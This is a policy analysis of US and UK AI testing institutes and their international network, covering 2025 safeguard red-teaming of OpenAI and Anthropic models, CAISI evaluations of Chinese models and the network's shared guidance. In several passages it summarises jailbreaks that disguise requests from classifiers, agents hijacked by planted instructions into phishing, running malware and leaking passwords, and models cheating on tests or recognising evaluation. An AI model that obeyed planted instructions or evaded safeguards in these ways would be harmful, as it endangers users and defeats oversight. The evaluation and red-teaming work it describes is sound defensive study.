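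AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past the safeguards on many questions. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by making engineering changes, changing how it enforces its rules, and further training its automatic filters. AISI judged that the safeguards were much stronger by the end. It concluded that anyone developing a universal jailbreak would need sophisticated techniques and would set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban the account before they finished.

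Both institutes tested Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters that detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several rounds of testing, some of them before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers received unprotected, partly protected and fully protected models, along with design documents and the filters' live scores. They found several ways to disguise harmful requests from the filters. One of these led Anthropic to redesign the filter system, because a patch would have blocked only that method.

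Britain learned a great deal from this work, but mostly through the access that OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI under their own arrangements with it. Neither company describes the two institutes passing findings to each other, and Anthropic does not separate AISI's discoveries from CAISI's. The institutes claimed a closer partnership. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) states that CAISI's research and evaluations were "completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute", and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits a "successful collaboration with CAISI". The institutes were attacking the same filters in the same months, so they probably did share findings, as the April 2024 memorandum encouraged them to. Even so, AISI could have done its work at OpenAI without any contact with CAISI.

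The June 2025 renaming had little visible effect on this work. AISI's testing at OpenAI began a month earlier and continued through the summer. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent came a month after the renaming and was a new kind of work for the centre, which had until then mainly measured what OpenAI's models could do.

Other allies got less than they had in 2024, when the two institutes published technical reports with scores and methods. In September 2025 both issued short notices that referred readers to the companies' posts. An official in Ottawa or Tokyo had to rely on the companies' accounts to learn what kinds of weakness the testers had found and that the companies had acted on them.

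### The technology deal and its suspension

On 18 September 2025, six days after the companies' posts, the United States and Britain signed a Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on cooperation in AI and other technologies. Its aims for AI include the partnership between CAISI and AISI, with joint work on measurement, standards and understanding the most advanced models. A week later NIST described the institutes' continuing work in very similar terms, though it did not mention the deal. Like the April 2024 memorandum, the deal recorded intentions, and it gave AISI no new right to see a model or a result.

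In December 2025, press reports said that Washington had suspended the deal over trade disagreements. There is no public evidence that the suspension affected the institutes, and their 2024 memorandum did not depend on the deal. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, still refers to a memorandum of understanding between them to share research and model testing. The two institutes published a joint assessment the same month.

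The suspension may have done less visible harm, such as slowing replies from Washington or reducing staff exchanges. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists no joint publication with CAISI between September 2025 and July 2026. That ten-month gap is weak evidence of such harm, because almost nine months passed between the o1 report and the safeguard posts, when there was no deal to suspend.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

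Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It planned to publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by 27 July, after which anyone with enough computing power could run it. The two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, one week after the model's release. The 2024 joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out four weeks after that model's release.

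The institutes ran two tests. One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that consists of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a known flaw and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for reaching milestones, the highest of which is running any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, which had been the best openly downloadable model for hacking in June. But Kimi K3 never reached the highest milestone, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

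The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 to step 11, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while two of the strongest models had done so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own once someone gave it a way in. They also noted that the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

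The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards, the filters around the model, switched off, so the comparison measures the models' full capabilities. Customers using the American products would get more refusals than the institutes did. The institutes could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, so they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

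The institutes cooperated more closely than in 2024, when each reported its own results. This time they presented one set of results under both names, without recording which of them ran each test. The simulated network looks like a British contribution, since AISI had been running models through attack simulations since early 2026. CAISI supplied the charts and the method for combining scores. The institutes did this within a week of the model's release, so they are presumably in regular contact.

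The subject was also politically easy, because no American company had secrets at stake and both governments had reason to learn what a Chinese model could do. The American models are included only for comparison and are described, without names, as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models."

### The evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's first published evaluation appeared on 30 September 2025, five days after its statement on the joint safeguard work. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others it had built with universities and federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, so the other six presumably covered security and censorship.

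The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved, taken from CAISI's December 2025 report on another Chinese model, which used the same method and also listed the earlier models.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek R1 |
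|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
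| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That is a fair description of the hacking results, but on general knowledge the best American and Chinese models were about a point apart, and DeepSeek's V3.1 did better than Opus 4 on both mathematics tests.

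The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI ran the models as agents in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions where they would encounter them. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow these instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked users' passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

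CAISI also claimed that US models had a price advantage, since one of them matched the best DeepSeek model's performance at 35% lower cost on average. Even so, downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

A ministry in Nairobi or Seoul considering building on a free Chinese model had good reason to read the hijacking results. Lutnick's political message about them was less helpful. He said the findings showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", a warning that, taken literally, also applies to French and British AI.

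### The later evaluations, and a full list

By late November 2026, CAISI had published at least five evaluations since the name change. NIST's news listing omits the one on Kimi K2 Thinking, so it may omit others.

| Published | Model tested | Main finding | American models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 |
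| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 at hacking and software tasks | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the American frontier | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Probably the best openly downloadable model at its release, about level with GPT-5.2 of December 2025 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
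| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), with AISI | Far behind the strongest American models at hacking | Not named in the text |

The GLM-5.2 report has 8 July on its cover but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI probably published it after 17 July.

The reports improved over time. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so it has an even chance when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800,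 which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times better. It would therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

The method lets CAISI say how many months one country's models trail another's, a number that ministers can easily remember. That number can also mislead them a little because it averages very different skills. V4 Pro almost matched GPT-5.5 at mathematics but solved only an estimated 32% of the hardest hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI based the 32% estimate on a subset of the tasks.

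The V4 Pro report gave allies results they could not easily have produced themselves. DeepSeek's own figures put the model about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI put it eight months behind. The difference came largely from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, two of which are not public. One of those two, PortBench, tests whether a model can rewrite a working program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer cannot train its model on a test it has never seen, so the results on the private tests are probably the better guide. But foreign institutes cannot repeat those tests and have to trust CAISI.

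Allied governments have some grounds to trust CAISI's evaluations, because it has also published findings that favoured Chinese models. In 2025 it reported that an American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on the model, though it gave way sooner than American models to attacks CAISI designed for it. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. On hacking, it refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build an attack when the request stated no malicious purpose.

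### The order to stop publishing

The administration began removing CAISI material from the web before it stopped CAISI from publishing more. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that the announcement of CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week. Neither the department nor the White House explained why. People familiar with the matter later said that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished the executive order on voluntary testing.

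Trump signed that order on 2 June. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials including Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, told CAISI about a week later to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing internally. Some officials resented what they saw as Cairncross's desire for more control over model evaluation, because the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Analysts quoted in the story expected CAISI to share less with the public and other researchers if the security agencies gained more control.

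Then, in July, CAISI published the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Perhaps the halt was temporary, or officials made an exception for Chinese models. An exception would fit the White House's wish for bad news about Chinese products to spread. CAISI published no further evaluations, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether.

That last claim is a little too strong. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comment on a draft document on 24 November, two weeks after the Associated Press story. "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, and "SI" means superintelligence. The draft covers testing methods, and CAISI had already published similar work, including guidance on the statistics of evaluations.

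In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a benchmark it had developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. About 30 frontier models got roughly half of them right, and the best got about two-thirds. The models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. An allied government could learn something about recent models' chemistry skills from the benchmark, but only through a private company. It could not rerun the test, because Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers cannot train on them.

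The June 2025 mandate cannot explain the halt. CAISI had published evaluations under it for about eight months before the White House told it to stop, and in late November 2026 NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* still listed the same six tasks as Lutnick's statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". The mandate does help explain what CAISI chose to publish, because it made adversaries' systems a subject of study. According to NIST, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 also directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China, which is why CAISI published the DeepSeek report.

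### Whether allies learn more about Chinese models than American ones

The five reports cover seven Chinese models, and none has an American model as its subject. On 5 May 2026, NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. CAISI had by then published three of these reports, on five models. That left at least 35 evaluations unpublished if NIST was counting models, and more if it was counting reports. Some of the 40 were of unreleased models. Chinese companies are unlikely to have given theirs to the US Commerce Department, so the unpublished evaluations almost certainly include some of American models. Transformer reported that CAISI also seems to have tested one of Anthropic's most powerful models in June 2026, days before the government restricted it. CAISI did not publish a report on that model.

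CAISI wrote about the models that allies needed the least help with. In July 2026 AISI published its own comparison, which found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind American models at hacking. CAISI's report the same month found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as a model released four months earlier. Britain could therefore have done without CAISI's report. A smaller institute, such as Kenya's, may have found it more useful, because such an institute might not have the staff or computing power to run these tests.

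Allies did learn something about American models from CAISI's reports on Chinese models, which include American scores for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report gives ExploitBench scores of 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8, with their outer safeguards disabled. A foreign government could not have measured this by buying the public versions. CAISI also tested how often American models, as sold to customers, helped with malicious requests. But it chose the tests to assess a Chinese competitor, and the scores came after the companies had launched the models. The reports do not describe any particular weakness in an American system, whereas the 2024 report on Claude stated that jailbreaks got past its safeguards in most cases.

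Since June 2025, allies have learned more from Washington's publications about how Chinese models fail than about how American ones do. There are three replies to this inference, some stronger than others.

One explanation is that CAISI owes the companies confidentiality. It tests American models under voluntary agreements, and a developer might stop volunteering if a government report exposed its weaknesses. CAISI doesn't need a Chinese company's cooperation to test a model that anyone can download. This surely explains part of the difference. But Britain's AISI also depends on the goodwill of American companies, and in spring 2026 it published evaluations of the hacking skills of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. American companies also evidently let CAISI publish their models' scores, with safeguards off, in its evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI could apparently publish more than it has without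 breaching confidentiality.

The second reply, that there was never much to lose, is stronger. The old US AI Safety Institute published full reports on only two American models, both in late 2024 and both with Britain, and CAISI has published none. The reports also stopped before the renaming. Neither NIST nor AISI lists a joint report on an American model after 18 December 2024, at least five months before Lutnick's announcement. But the old institute had agreements with two developers, while CAISI had them with five by May 2026, so CAISI published less even though it had far more to report on American models.

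Allies may still learn a great deal in private, and this is the hardest objection to assess. The memorandum with Britain was apparently still in place in July 2026, and the Kimi K3 assessment shows that the two staffs could work together quickly even after the order to stop publishing. CAISI also runs much of its testing on Inspect, AISI's software. The British quite likely know some of what is in the unpublished evaluations.

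The documents that companies publish with their models suggest that information also flows the other way. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, so it may find more. CAISI may also report its discoveries to the companies on terms that prevent publication. Either way, Britain seems to provide more information about the weaknesses of American models than it receives.

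Even if the private channel is as good as optimists hope, it also mainly serves Britain. Canada and Australia may receive classified findings through their own intelligence ties to Washington, though nothing public confirms it. There is no sign of a private exchange with Japan, South Korea, Singapore or Kenya about particular American models. Their officials have to rely on what CAISI publishes, and it has published no model evaluations since 23 July 2026.

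## The international network after it dropped "safety" from its name

Governments without a private channel to CAISI still have the Network, a group of ten testing bodies that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It gives officials from Singapore, Japan or Kenya a reason to meet American testers, as it did before the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI. The officials learn more about how to test models, but they learn almost nothing about any particular American model, as was already the case when the Network had "safety" in its name.

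### What the members planned to share

The Network has not arranged access to unreleased models, and even without it, anyone can read the documents that developers publish. It can therefore help allies only with test results and test methods.

The statement that governments adopted at the Seoul summit in May 2024 suggested that institutes might exchange evaluations or develop them together, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank IAPS, advised members to decide which kinds of information to share and to set up ways of sharing it. The network's mission statement also allowed for sharing results.

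The institutes began with testing methods. During the first joint test, staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes met every week to compare their work. The test did not aim at "novel or safety-oriented results", according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). In the report on the second test, in February 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned readers not to take the scores as evidence that any system was unsafe or fit for release. The Network may have shared findings about American models privately, but nothing it has published shows that it did.

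### The July 2025 test of AI agents

The Network's directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, alongside a machine-learning conference and about six weeks after Lutnick announced CAISI. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists every member except Kenya as attending, including the United States.

For the meeting, the Network published a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content, led by Australia and Canada, and the results of a third joint test, which dealt with agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls the test the largest the members had run. Nine of the ten members took part, all but the United States.

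Singapore led the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), lists 158 tasks, most from public benchmarks. The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight other languages. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as getting hold of another person's chat history. In others, the agent was on a harmless errand and met an attempt to hijack it, such as a planted instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the user had left out something important or missed a danger, such as a password in one of several posts to be published. The tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real harm.

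Two models acted as agents, two others graded them, and people fluent in each language then checked the grades. The agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English. The better agent's highest pass rate in any language was about 57%, and the other's was about 35%, whereas pass rates in the earlier test of ordinary conversation had reached about 99%. The members warned that the two tests used different models and covered different subjects, and that the new data set was small. Agents also failed if they refused a harmless task or could not use the tools, so a 40% pass rate does not mean that they did something harmful in the other 60%.

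The result on graders is more useful to a foreign government. The grading models disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages. An institute that relies on automatic grading may therefore overstate the safety of any agent it tests, including the American agents that allied institutes test after release.

Britain led the other half, on hacking. British, Australian and EU staff ran two public sets of hacking challenges on two openly available models, then changed one setting at a time to see how much each change affected the scores. They allowed each attempt up to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Doubling the limit added almost no successes, although the members cautioned that a stronger model might make better use of the extra tokens. Making the models' output more random lowered one model's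 scores and hardly affected the other's. The models ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may be too low.

The Network did not name any of the six models, though the reports on the first two tests had named theirs. Seah and colleagues describe one of the agents only as larger and closed, meaning that its developer had not released the weights. It may well have been an American commercial product. A minister in Ottawa could learn that it failed at least four tasks in ten in every language, but not who sold it. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives the main aim as "improving testing methods, not ranking models". That is a fair reason not to rank the models, but leaving out the names also withheld the one finding about a commercial model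 that the Network could have shared.

The American absence from the third test is hard to attribute to the new mandate. The United States had already done less in the second test than in the first. The institutes must have needed months to choose, adapt and translate the tasks for the third, so the United States had probably decided against joining, or had failed to decide, before 3 June.

### San Diego and the new name

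The members met again in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and that Britain had taken on the role of coordinator. The government did not explain in the announcement what became of the post of chair, which the United States had held. AISI later wrote of being coordinator "in 2026", so the role may pass to another member.

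The American account, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), came two months later. It adds that CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, which the British announcement leaves out, but it does not mention Britain's role as coordinator. It also credits CAISI with founding the Network, although the Network was founded seven months before CAISI took that name. Each government evidently wanted its own public to see it as the leader.

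No government has said publicly who proposed dropping "safety". The headline of MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) emphasized the missing word, while the British statement discussed the group's long-term priorities. The new name suited the US government. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its industry consortium in 2026, and attributes that change to a recommendation in the AI Action Plan. But Britain had dropped the word from its institute's name before the United States did, and may not have needed persuading.

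NIST was more open about why the United States stayed, writing that CAISI took part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" and would keep advocating for US interests in the Network. This follows the clause in Lutnick's statement about dominating international standards.

### The consensus paper of February 2026

In February 2026 the members published what they had agreed in San Diego as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The eight points of agreement are sensible and rather general. Testers should know why they are running a test, publish enough for others to repeat it, check the quality of their results, state the uncertainty in their figures and write conclusions that non-specialists can follow. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards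 may work less well in some of them.

A foreign government can learn more about the state of the Network from the questions its members left open. They had not settled whether a test should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, what testers with little money should do first, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it. More than a year after the Network's founding, they also had not settled what information to share and what to keep back, though IAPS had urged them to do so at the start.

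### The first guidance, July 2026

The next meeting with a published account took place in Seoul in July 2026, again alongside a machine-learning conference. The members had also planned to meet at the India AI Impact Summit after the February paper. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Seoul discussions, which included companies and civil society groups, and introduces the Network's first guidance document. It does not list the governments that attended, so US attendance is unconfirmed.

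The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is published under the Network's new initials, NAAIMES. It is for outside evaluators who test models for businesses and governments, and it covers tests that software grades.

If a ministry hires a firm to compare two models, the firm should first write down which ability it wants to measure and look for an existing benchmark that measures it. If the strongest models all score near the top of that benchmark, it cannot distinguish between them and the firm should choose another. The firm must grade both models in the same way, but it may prompt them differently if the ministry wants to know the best that each can do. It should then divide the questions into three separate sets, with two to five questions for early trials, roughly 70 to 80% for improving the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final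 run only. If the firm reported a score on the same questions it used to improve its prompts, the score would overstate the model's ability.

These rules address a problem from the Network's first joint test, in which scores depended on how much work each institute put into its prompts. Under the guidance, evaluators should record every change they make to the prompts, the reason for it and how the score changed. Readers can then judge how much of a result comes from the tester's work on the prompts.

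Evaluators should also record whether the model's safeguards were on and which company hosted it, since performance can vary by host. They should read transcripts for signs that the model cheated, for example by looking up the answers online, or recognised that it was taking a test. An official in Tokyo could use this advice to read CAISI's comparisons more critically, or to test an American model once it is on sale, but it would not help with a model that the official cannot use.

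The United States supplied much of the content. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's guide to automated benchmarks, which was out for public comment as a draft in February, and refers readers to it at least ten times. It also cites a NIST paper on cheating and a joint paper by AISI and CAISI on reading test logs. Britain and Singapore also contributed a good deal, including the two testing programs the guidance recommends, AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. But a government did not have to belong to the Network to read any of this, and NIST had posted its draft publicly online.

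*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, repeats a long list of exclusions. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something. Attacking safeguards was the main work that AISI and CAISI did with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, and hacking tests usually involve agents. The guidance therefore omits the tests from which governments learn most about danger.

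The document also leaves out the interpretation of results, although shared approaches to interpreting tests were one of the four priorities in the Network's mission statement. A practical excuse is that this was a first document, and new evaluators usually run automatic tests first. The members wrote that they might cover the excluded areas later.

The table sets out what the Network's main outputs gave its members.

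| Output | Kind of information | Models | American part |
|---|---|---|---|
| First joint test, November 2024 | Methods, with results on a public model | Llama 3.1 405B | Joint leader of the test; chair of the Network |
| Second joint test, February 2025 | Methods, with results on public models | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Input and analysis |
| Third joint test, July 2025 | Methods, with results that readers cannot tie to a model | Six, unnamed | Not among the participants |
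| Consensus paper, February 2026 | Methods | None | Hosted the meeting behind it |
| Guidance, July 2026 | Methods | None | NIST draft used as a base |
| Papers by single members, 2026 | Methods | None | No American paper listed |

None of these outputs gave a member access to an unreleased model, or a finding about a named American model that it could not have produced itself. The Network shared methods under both its old and new names. Its joint tests also produced results as a by-product, but since 2024 the Network has first stopped naming the models in those results and then stopped sharing results.

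### What Thurnherr thought the two leading institutes should share

In March 2025, three months before the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI, Lara Thurnherr of King's College London published *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*. The paper sets out in some detail what the two institutes should tell the Network's other members. It starts from the fact that only these two had both a leading role in the Network and frontier companies at home.

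She asks whether information that would be useful to share contains company secrets or other sensitive material, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or endanger national security. If neither is true, the institutes should share it by default. If either is true, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might share it with one trusted ally. When the answer is unclear, they should decide case by case.

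| Thurnherr's advice | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute, standards for evaluation and for managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research, forecasts of risks and capabilities, detailed test methods, results of pre-release tests once the model is out, results of later tests |
| Keep from the Network | Results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, weights and other company secrets |

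Some of her reasons for sharing concern American and British self-interest. If institutes agree on how to test, companies from the two countries face fewer conflicting demands abroad and have less reason to move to countries with weak rules. Sharing also builds trust that the two governments may need later, and partners who have the methods can take on some of the work. But companies that lose trust in an institute can stop showing it their models, and every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. She notes that leaked test results could direct a rival towards promising research, and that methods for bringing out a model's dangerous abilities could help someone misuse it. She also worries that institutes which share too much may all end up testing in the same way and missing the same things.

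The Network has done roughly what Thurnherr put in the top row, at least for test standards and software. It has avoided everything in the bottom row, as she advised, though the 2024 tests of Claude and o1 show Britain and the United States sharing some of that information with each other. The case-by-case information is missing from the Network's published work, which has included no results from CAISI's own evaluations of released American models, although Thurnherr thought a leak of such results would be less damaging than a leak before release. These are the findings that Japan or South Korea would most want and could most plausibly get.

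Part of Thurnherr's argument still applies under the new mandate. Sparing American companies conflicting foreign demands fits CAISI's instructions well, and could even justify sharing more with the European AI Office. Nothing in Lutnick's list of tasks corresponds to her arguments from trust and from a duty to other countries. She expected her scheme to need frequent revision, because the Network might change and so might the two institutes' advantages.

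### What Canada thinks evaluators should disclose

After the February paper, members divided up the open questions. Singapore wrote on testing whole products, France on what to do first when resources are short, and the EU AI Office also contributed a paper. Canada, whose AI Safety Institute also goes by the initials CAISI, took the question of disclosure. Its paper, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, appeared on 8 July 2026.

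The paper recommends openness as the default. Evaluators should explain what a test is for, how it worked, which version of the model it used and with what settings, and how uncertain the result is, and should disclose any link to the developer. To illustrate the uncertainty, the paper gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. That model might score anywhere from 74 to 89% on similar questions, so a rival with 87 is not clearly better. The paper says evaluators should hold back dangerous content, such as questions about building weapons, along with techniques for breaking safeguards and enough of their test questions to stop developers from training on them.

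The institute then distinguishes between audiences and goes further than Thurnherr, suggesting that evaluators could securely send results that document jailbreaks to trustworthy bodies, such as members of the Network. Under Thurnherr's test, such results would probably stay out of the Network because they could help criminals if they leaked. The two disagree about how well ten governments can keep a secret. Canada has an interest in wider sharing because it would receive more than it gave, but that does not make the case for sharing wrong. A new jailbreak for an American model endangers Canadians once the model is on sale in Canada.

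The Canadian paper discusses the risks of misuse and of spoiled tests but not developers' commercial secrets, which are the most important obstacle for American models. CAISI's agreements with the companies might require it to refuse a Canadian request even if it fully trusted the Canadians. The paper is also not binding. It says that evaluators "could" send such results to members, which suggests that the Network had no established practice of doing so in July 2026.

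The United States wrote none of the papers in the series, according to the lists that Canada and AISI published. CAISI still influences the Canadian institute, which recommends an American template for evaluation reports and follows NIST AI 800-2 on disclosure.

### Whether the narrower scope kept Washington in

The documents show that the American role changed more than it shrank. Between June 2025 and February 2026, American officials attended the Vancouver meeting, hosted the San Diego one, and told the public that the Network's conclusions reflected CAISI's drafts. By July 2026, one of those drafts was the main foundation of the guidance. Over the same period, the United States did not take part in the joint test or the series of papers, and Britain took over the organising.

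A defender of the new name would argue that it made continued US participation possible. CAISI answers to officials who associate the word "safety" with regulation, and its mandate gives it a reason to attend meetings about measurement and standards. Its staff would have found it harder to justify taking part in a network devoted to AI safety. Without the United States, the Network would also have lost the government with the closest ties to most frontier developers. Rebecca Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she calls the Network one of the most tangible innovations to come out of the AI summits and says she wants it linked to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

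The United States went to Vancouver under its new mandate while the Network still had its old name, which weakens the case that the name change kept it in the Network. No public document records an American threat to leave. Washington might have lost interest by the end of 2025 if the old name had stayed, but that is a guess.

Critics can point to a change in the purpose of the work. In 2024 the members described themselves as technical organisations that would help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI. The 2026 guidance opens with trust and "confident adoption", and most of its advice would be as useful to a company choosing a chatbot as to a government worried about weapons. The accounts of San Diego and Seoul do not mention a fourth joint test. That is a loss for smaller institutes, because staff in Nairobi who wrote tasks and annotated results in Kiswahili in 2025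 learned things they could not have learned from a guide.

The Network had no findings about unreleased American models to lose, so it is too strong to say that the renaming emptied it. Its members also ran their largest joint test after CAISI's creation and without American help, which suggests that they could run another. Allies may have lost some practice in testing because of the narrower scope, but they probably lost little knowledge of particular models.

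AISI wrote after Seoul that the members would next agree on further best practices, with a focus on agents. It gave no date for another meeting, but the Network has tended to meet alongside the big machine-learning conferences, so NeurIPS in December 2026 would be an obvious occasion. Guidance on agents would be more useful to allies than the first document, because most of what AISI and CAISI have published about hacking comes from tests of agents.

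## The June 2026 export order that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models

Testing methods are of little use to a government that cannot access the model. Until June 2026, a foreign institute that wanted to use an American model mainly needed the company's consent. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from the rest, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick withdrew the order 18 days later.

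Lutnick used export controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another part of his department, administers under a 2018 law. CAISI has no such power, and he could have sent the same letter if the US AI Safety Institute had kept its old name and mandate.

### How an export rule can stop a test

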